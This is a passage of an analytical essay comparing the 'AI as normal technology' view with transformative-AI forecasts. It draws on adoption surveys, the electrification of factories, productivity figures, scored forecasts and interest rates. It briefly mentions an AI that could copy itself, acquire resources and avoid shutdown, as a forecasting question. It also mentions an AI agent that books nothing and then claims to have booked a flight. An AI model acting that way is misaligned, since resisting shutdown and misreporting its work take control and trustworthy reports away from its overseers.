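| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
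| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Developers have to learn from how people use their products, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect developers to repeat this learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

They have another reason to expect gradual change. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. Because the economically valuable tasks keep changing, they doubt that AI will automate most of them at any one moment.

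### Safety and useful work

Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution can be sensible. Its maker, Epic, found it accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

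Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers' work does not consist of answering exam questions. Testing whether AI can sort legal requests by area of law is easy because each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing takes judgement, so AI's ability to do it is harder to test, but automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor think the only reliable test is to build the product and try it with professionals.

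Narayanan also points to radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Employment in radiology is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan says no one has identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this growth. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

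Some of the essay is already out of date. In April 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan thought AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, but by 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Demonstrations still need checking, however. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied public student projects because Google had not released the code. They did accept the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

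### How factories adopted electricity

The essay's main historical model is the electrification of factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity barely affected the productivity statistics.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove each machine through ceiling shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of production. This required different buildings and new ways of controlling the work. Workers had more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently. Firms could find out what worked only by trying it.

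An office that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps all its forms and approval meetings is much like the factory with one large motor. If a report takes a day to write and then waits two weeks for approval, writing it in an hour makes little difference.

One cause of the 40-year delay is weaker for AI. Factory owners had expensive steam engines and buildings that would last for decades, and many waited for them to wear out. A firm that adopts AI has much less to scrap, though it still has to reorganise work.

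### Does instant access change the pace?

Electricity companies had to lay cables to each customer, while OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model in a day. Enthusiasts often cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, faster than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that "deployment is not diffusion". The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks that are of little use until one's friends join, and with services that at first required a subscription or an invitation. It also stops after two months, when curious people had tried ChatGPT but few had changed how they worked. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users. Growth later picked up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

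Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. They also say that use rose dramatically when GPT-5, released in August 2025, selected a thinking model automatically if a question seemed to need it. That increase helps their critics, because a single update removed the obstacle without anyone having to form a new habit. Companies can fix obstacles of that kind more quickly than those that require a hospital to reorganise.

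Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that AI's arrival feels faster than the internet's. In the 1990s, people waited for computers to become affordable and tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before paying for it themselves. Now they have to decide whether to use each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly, but by much less than it seems.

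*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, objects to comparing AI with the personal computer. It prefers comparisons with social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years, and complains that surveys of adults miss companies that build AI into their own software. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. Its more basic objection is that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions and not about the technology. That is a fair objection to calling AI "normal", but institutions still affect how soon the economy changes.

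### Could AI install itself?

The fullest reply from the other side is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by Scott Alexander. He argues that AI fits into existing work because it is general and somewhat like a person. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its systems and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without anyone's approval.

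Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys asked different questions, so both sets of figures may be accurate. Neither survey shows that hospitals treat more patients or make fewer mistakes.

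Future AI might also adapt itself to a job. Second Thoughts notes that employers had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies, while a flexible enough AI could fit itself to the job as it stands. Skilled people who join a company learn its unwritten rules by watching and asking questions, and the company doesn't have to reorganize around them. If AI could do the same, the slow adoption of today's models would mainly show that they are not yet good enough, and would be a poor guide to how fast better ones will spread.

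Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up work that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation holds up the rest. In competitive fields such as law, both sides can use AI to produce more documents without benefiting society.

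A more capable AI could probably learn a firm's unwritten knowledge, but it could not pass a law. Alexander expects superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. He may be right, but that influence could only begin once superintelligence existed.

### Who sets the pace?

Alexander also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Courts and hospitals are unusually cautious, and he expects the boldest users to determine how fast AI spreads. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the important users are AI companies, the government and the armed forces, so the scenario could still happen if the rest of the economy adopted AI slowly.

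Bold users could put pressure on cautious ones. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups might take business from firms that follow the rules by ignoring them, as Uber did with taxi laws. An AI company could even open its own accounting firm, for example, instead of trying to sell software to reluctant accountants.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where caution has helped companies succeed. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and closed. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Waymo has the best safety record and leads the market. But car crashes are public and sometimes fatal, and regulators can stop the cars. A firm that uses AI to write advertisements or reconcile accounts faces much weaker limits, so the bypass argument is stronger there.

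AI companies are the hardest case for the normal-technology view, because they face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster AI research would not remove the obstacles outside those companies. But in a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is a step towards recursive self-improvement but falls short of it.

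Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also assumes that people will stay in control of the pace of change. Second Thoughts reduces the argument to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to remain cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to encourage caution, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That works as long as human checking improves the results. If AI became more reliable than the people checking it, competition would push firms to drop the checks. The forecast of slow change therefore depends partly on people choosing to be cautious, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise.

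Slow adoption also does not protect against misuse. As Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026, an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using AI to cause harm. Their separate argument about those risks relies on strengthening society's defences.

### Users and revenue in 2026

Revenue is the best evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion. A month earlier, Reuters cited one source who said Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

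If those reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Their revenue is growing remarkably fast, but from a small base. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which could be far less than it is worth to them, or more if many are still experimenting. It also gives little indication of whether sales will justify the companies' spending on data centres.

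Surveys of firms show slower change. On one version of the US Census Bureau's question about AI use, the share of businesses that said they use AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. If these two points lie on a standard S-curve, half of American firms would be using AI about three and a half years after the later survey, and nine-tenths after about nine years. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they give an idea of the pace. The survey counts a firm whose owner drafts emails with ChatGPT the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

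Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. This fits the normal-technology view, but the share would also stay flat if firms that already benefited from AI began to benefit ten times as much.

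Profits might also lag because adopting AI is expensive. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that firms adopting AI spend heavily on reorganisation, data systems and integration, which can temporarily raise production costs. Flat profits could mean that AI is not helping, or that firms are still paying to adopt it.

### More code, but not much more software

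AI has spread furthest in programming, which offers early evidence of whether extra work leads to more output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (as described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

At the top of that range, programmers produced 2.8 times as much code activity but 1.3 times as many releases. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and make sure it works with everything else. Anthropic's code output has likewise grown much faster than its pace of progress.

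Downloads are a harsher and perhaps unfair test. People have limited time for new apps, so better software may replace old software without raising total downloads. Many companies also write programs only for their own use, and these don't appear in download counts. The fall from 180% to 30% is therefore better evidence of a bottleneck than the lack of extra downloads.

### Productivity and jobs

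"AI as Normal Technology" takes its most detailed estimate of AI's effect on American productivity from August 2024, when 40% of adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points.

Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, workers would have to use AI for 40% of their hours to raise productivity by 10%. More capable models could raise the 25% gain, and people now use AI more, so the 2024 estimate is probably too low for 2026. Even the upper end of that estimate would be hard to see in national statistics, because American productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next.

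Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that the American economy looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. Growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson concluded that AI's economic effects so far fitted those of a normal general-purpose technology, though he disagreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about its dangers.

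Young workers may be an exception. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, who found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025. Employment of experienced workers in those jobs was stable. In August 2026 the Stanford group estimated that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

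It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Hamel and Zanini also cite a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for such entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Something else must have started the decline, although AI could have made it worse later. If AI is responsible, it has affected one group of workers within about three years, which is quick compared with electricity.

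### Electricity, computers and the internet

The table compares AI with earlier technologies. The electricity figure comes from David's history, the computer figure from the Census Bureau, and the internet figure from the Pew Research Center.

| Technology | What the figure counts | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | US factory machine power supplied by electric motors | Under 5% in 1899 | About 50% by 1920 |
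| Personal computers | US households with a computer | 8% in 1984 | 51% in 2000 |
| Internet | US adults online | 14% in 1995 | About 50% in 2000 |
| Generative AI | US adults who use it | Almost none before late 2022 | 40% in August 2024 |
| AI in business | US firms that use it | About 18% | About 22%, eight months later |

Generative AI seems to have reached individuals faster than any of the others. The study behind the 40% figure found that personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after their mass-market launch. But a computer in 1984 cost a household a large part of a month's income, so a family that bought one probably used it often, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may even have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

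The comparison with factories is even worse, because a factory that got half its power from electric motors depended on them all day, while a firm can count as an AI user if it hardly uses AI. On the S-curve fitted to the Census figures, the share of firms using AI would rise from 5% to 50% in about eight years, compared with about twenty for electric motors. The real difference is probably smaller, because the AI figure measures something much easier to achieve.

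A Federal Reserve (2026) speech describes how personal computers expanded people's ability to invent over about 50 years. By that standard, it is too early to expect AI to have much effect on the productivity figures. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so American firms have had about four years to reorganise around it. Four years after Edison opened his power station, hardly any factories used electric motors. The ordinary growth of 2026 is weak evidence that AI's effects will stay ordinary, but it counts against forecasts that expected visible change across the whole economy by now.

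## Which predictions would tell the two views apart?

The ordinary growth of 2026 is weak evidence because most people who expect AI to transform the world did not expect growth to change this soon. An observation helps to decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this difference as the observation's probability if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right.

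Suppose someone gives the transformative-AI view a 20% chance and the normal-technology view 80%, which makes the odds 1 to 4. If the transformative-AI view is right, she thinks there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI company will have let AI run its research for a year without human direction. If the normal-technology view is right, she thinks the chance is 2%. The likelihood ratio is 20, so if this happens, the odds become 20 to 4 and her confidence in the transformative-AI view rises to 83%.

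If the event does not happen, the ratio is 60% divided by 98%, or about 0.61, and her confidence falls only to 13%. The drop is small because the event had only a 40% chance even under the transformative-AI view. Forecasters who expect a breakthrough by 2035 similarly lose little confidence when 2028 passes without one. Their response is evasive only if they never name a date by which they would change their minds.

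The table adds a benchmark that AI might saturate, meaning models would score as well as human experts on it. All the numbers are invented.

| Observation | Chance on transformative-AI view | Chance on normal-technology view | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs a company's research for a year | 40% | 2% | 20 | 83% |
| It does not | 60% | 98% | 0.61 | 13% |
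| AI saturates a benchmark | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| It does not | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 11% |

If both views expect AI to saturate a benchmark, its success doesn't help tell them apart. Failure would be more informative. Something like this happened in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed. This progress was very fast, but leading figures on both sides had already said it could happen by 2027 or 2028.

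Forecasters also have to record their probabilities before the result arrives. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled counts against his forecast. Nobody can make the same comparison for the normal-technology view, because its proponents never said how large a speed-up would surprise them. METR's estimate is also imprecise. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, which would fit almost any forecast.

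### What both sides expected

In July 2025 people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who took part, then wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and with Narayanan and Kapoor from the other side.

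They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Until then, automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress would speed up "but not dramatically so". AI would be mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods. Industries would hand tasks over to AI slowly, as they came to trust it.

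They also thought AI could saturate nearly all of 2025's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unreliable at ordinary errands in 2029. Their example was booking a flight to Paris. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but will not accidentally book one to London, or book nothing and then claim to have booked it. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

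They disagreed about what comes after that, and how soon. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate sharply once AI had fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years, but they accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed.

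The two sides also disagree about how much high benchmark scores exaggerate AI's usefulness, though both accept that they do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. A model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of 200 hours on the programming tasks that are easiest to check and only four hours on a company's ordinary work. Either side could find support for its view by looking at only one of these numbers.

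### How the shared predictions have held up

A year later, the shared predictions have a mixed record. AI beat the benchmarks at least as quickly as expected. Growth and unemployment have stayed in their usual ranges, much as predicted. The claim that AI could not work alone for long was too cautious, since Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that agents can work alone for long periods on some tasks.

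Whether research has sped up "dramatically" depends on what the word means. Doubling the pace at one company seems like a lot, but people were still directing the research. A reader of the Asterisk article had asked about almost exactly this case: would AI still count as normal technology if it did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people supplied the ideas? Both sides can fit this case into their accounts, so it is more useful to ask whether people's share of the work keeps shrinking.

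The prediction about new science is harder to judge. In late November 2026 Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm the proof, it would be a far greater achievement than either side expected so soon. Even then, it would not quite contradict the prediction, because a human was involved and mathematics is unusually easy to check.

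A milder prediction shows how quickly people can lose track of what they meant. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had been wrong, then looked again and found the result ambiguous. Her forecast for the time horizon on software tasks was easier to score, and by early March it was clearly too low.

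The largest change since the article is in the *AI 2027* team's forecasts. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland signed it, their median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, respectively. They agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave AI that can do all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

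The two views therefore no longer agree about the next few years, so 2027 will be a test. If one view gave a 50% chance that AI could do all white-collar work by the end of 2027 and the other gave 2%, the arrival of such AI by then would favor the first view by a likelihood ratio of 25. Its absence would have a ratio of about a half, enough to lower someone's confidence in the first view from 50% to about 34%. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would leave both forecasts untested.

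### Can rivals agree on a test?

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for tests like this more formally. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The study was about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, rather than whether it would transform the economy, but people's answers to both questions depend on many of the same beliefs about the speed of AI progress.

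The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 AI experts and generalist forecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks, and proposed questions that would be resolved by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was and what chance they would give a catastrophe by 2100 if that answer turned out to be correct.

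The researchers used these estimates to score each question in two ways. One score measured how much a person expected the answer to change their own forecast. The other measured how much closer the answer would bring the two groups' forecasts. A question can score high on the first and low on the second if the answer would make both groups more worried by the same amount.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other after discussion.

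An average of 1 point means that participants expected most of their disagreement to remain in 2030. Some answers could still matter, since a question with a 10% chance of closing half the gap would also score 1 point. The groups were much closer about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become powerful enough to be dangerous, and events before 2030 could settle only part of that.

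### How have the forecasts scored?

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared how far each quantity had moved with how far its own scenario had predicted it would move. It concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised its estimate to about 75%.

Some of their predictions were close. The scenario gave its leading company $18 billion in annualised revenue, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. One clear miss was their prediction that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as in their main model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on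 the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The authors got an overall figure of 58–66% by averaging across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. The estimate for AI's effect on research speed scored 17%. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mainly because the group had changed its mind about how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025.

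The 65% grade is only weak evidence against the transformative-AI view. *AI 2027* placed the whole path from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of that pace, its authors estimate that the path would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 once they account for slower growth in computing power and staff. Either would be very surprising on the normal-technology view. A good grade for 2025 would also have been weak evidence for the transformative-AI view, since the graded predictions were mostly about benchmarks, revenue and hardware before the feedback loop was supposed to become strong.

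The authors also listed what to watch in 2026. In their scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion by September, but the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The scenario also has AI speeding up research 1.9 times by the end of the year. Zvi reports Lifland's calculation that, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's contribution to research there is about five months ahead of the scenario. The time horizon is no longer much use as a check, because the authors' original model implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and METR's tasks cannot reliably measure even a 50% horizon beyond 16 hours.

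An outside review, the EA Forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, also grades Aschenbrenner's forecasts. It marks him wrong for predicting that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It leaves his prediction of AGI by 2027 open, because models had not shown that they could do research alone from start to finish.

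Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has the nearest deadline. Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had been more precise and had included milestones. If the prediction fails, that would count against Anthropic's judgement but only slightly help tell the two views apart, because even the Redwood author, who takes fast AI progress seriously, thought it was unlikely to come true.

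### Did the sceptical forecasters do better?

Sceptical forecasters have done worse at predicting AI benchmark results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to forecast several of these results in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred. The AI specialists gave about 25%, but they also underestimated progress.

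A single result with those probabilities would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in the specialists' favour. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI's technical progress. It is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected AI to do well on benchmarks but doubted that this would change the economy quickly.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress too. Respondents to a 2025 AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also predicted only about half of what AI companies actually earned. If AI were impressive in tests but useless in practice, we would expect the opposite errors.

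Both experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 between surveys in mid-2025 and spring 2026. A forecaster whose estimates keep moving in the same direction is probably updating too slowly. Zvi criticizes people who changed their minds only after METR's report for this, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

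### Nordhaus's signs of a singularity

Economic statistics could show whether AI is changing more than benchmark scores. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2015), William Nordhaus worked out what those statistics should look like before a singularity, which he defined as economic growth above 20% a year. His model combines ordinary labour with "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar assets that improve rapidly.

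The outcome depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital. If σ is below 1, growth in income per person falls towards zero. If it is above 1, information capital's share of the economy rises towards 100%, until the economy consists of information capital producing more information capital, and growth keeps accelerating. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more effective each year, growth takes off after about 70 years. Workers' share of income falls almost to zero, but their wages rise steeply because total income is growing so fast.

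Nordhaus looked for six signs of this in American data up to the mid-2010s.

| Sign | What he found |
|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous, since it is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it had fallen to about 1% a year |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but the threshold is about a century away |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
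| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but the threshold is more than a century away |
| Productivity is accelerating outside the computer industry | No |

Two signs were weakly positive. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Capital's share was around 40% and had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100. The last test in the table checked whether statisticians had failed to measure the benefits of computers. If they had, industries that use computers should have shown unexplained gains, but those industries did not.

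Newer figures change the picture only slightly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the non-farm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That leaves about 46% for capital, which would take another 72 years to reach 80% if it rose by 0.47 points a year. Building data centres has presumably also raised information capital's share, but American growth in 2026 was still ordinary.

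In an EA Forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity*, one reader thought Nordhaus would probably put the chance of a singularity before 2100 no higher than 10%, but suggested asking him. His tests do not justify a figure that low. He extended slow trends from before modern AI in a straight line, which assumes that AI will not suddenly become able to replace workers. On the transformative-AI view, most of his tests should stay negative until research has been automated and then change abruptly. They can confirm an explosion in growth but are poor at predicting it, because capital's share of income would reach 80% only when growth was already extraordinary.

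### What do interest rates imply?

Interest rates could give an earlier signal, because they depend on what people expect. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI would push long-term real interest rates up today. (The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and the EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what investors know.)

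Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save now. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason either. In both cases people save less and borrow more, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard formula gives the real rate as

r = ρ + γg

where g is the growth of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, including any chance that they will not live to spend their savings, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they become richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, it would be 31%.

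Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. In early 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded only about 1.5% above inflation. Either transformative AI was not close, or markets were wrong and people who expected it soon could profit by betting on higher rates.

The argument is strong against the idea that investors were confident of imminent transformation, but much weaker against the idea that they thought it possible. Suppose explosive growth of 30% a year has a 10% chance of starting in 20 years and otherwise never comes. With the same values as before, the real yield on a 30-year bond should rise only from 3% to about 3.3%. A 50% chance would raise it to about 5.1%. The rise is modest because a bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays ordinary, so that outcome has the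 most influence on its price.

| Chance that 30% growth starts in 20 years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

By 2025 the yield on 30-year inflation-protected bonds had risen to about 2.5%. The argument predicts a rise, but government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move yields by a percentage point. To isolate AI's effect, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined how yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they would have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth.

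Andrews and Farboodi suggest two explanations within a standard model. Investors may have lowered their expectations for growth, or they may have come to see extreme outcomes (abundance or extinction) as less likely. Neither explanation fits with investors coming to expect transformative AI. However, the sample is small, and an impressive release can still disappoint investors who expected something better. If few investors think about AI beyond the next few years, prices could also be slow to reflect the prospect of transformative AI.

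### Who has bet on it?

Bets would force people to state their probabilities, but public bets on AI and growth are rare. In one, Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that American productivity would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029, and the economist Robert Gordon bet that it would not. The result will hardly help tell the two views apart, because a useful but ordinary technology could push growth to 2%. A bet on whether world output will ever grow by 10% in a year would distinguish them much better.

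In the EA Forum discussion of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. Such bets are hard to arrange because anyone who expects extinction or unlimited wealth soon after AGI has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards. The sceptic can instead pay first and collect a larger sum later if nothing happens, making the bet a kind of loan. As the commenter acknowledged, the believer should then accept only if the terms are better than a bank's.

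### Tests to watch

According to a comment in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. He didn't specify how well it would have to work, so it will be hard to agree on whether this happened. The Asterisk article says its writers are working together on better measures. One candidate for measuring the pace of AI research is OpenAI's published record of how its models have improved at predicting text. Zvi reports that OpenAI has asked other companies to publish similar records.

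METR's work at Anthropic suggests the most useful near-term test, which is whether the pace of AI progress levels off in 2027. The Indian Express quotes METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks to further progress, and Lorica describes the finding as applying to the next year. The pace should level off if human judgement or experimental compute is a firm limit. If it keeps rising without a matching rise in staff and hardware, self-sustaining acceleration becomes much more likely. Another test will come around 2030 if limits on compute, power, data and money slow the growth of AI's inputs.

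The table lists the main tests. Its dates are rough estimates of when a result could first substantially change how likely a reasonable person thinks each view is.

| Observable | Normal-technology view expects | Transformative-AI view expects | Present value | Earliest informative date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress at a leading company | A limited speed-up that levels off | A speed-up that keeps growing | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
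| AI research without human direction | People still choose problems and judge results | Possible in 2027, likely by the early 2030s | None of Anthropic's research tasks | End of 2027 |
| AI that can do all white-collar work | Not for decades | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the AI Futures Project's forecast | Not achieved | End of 2027 |
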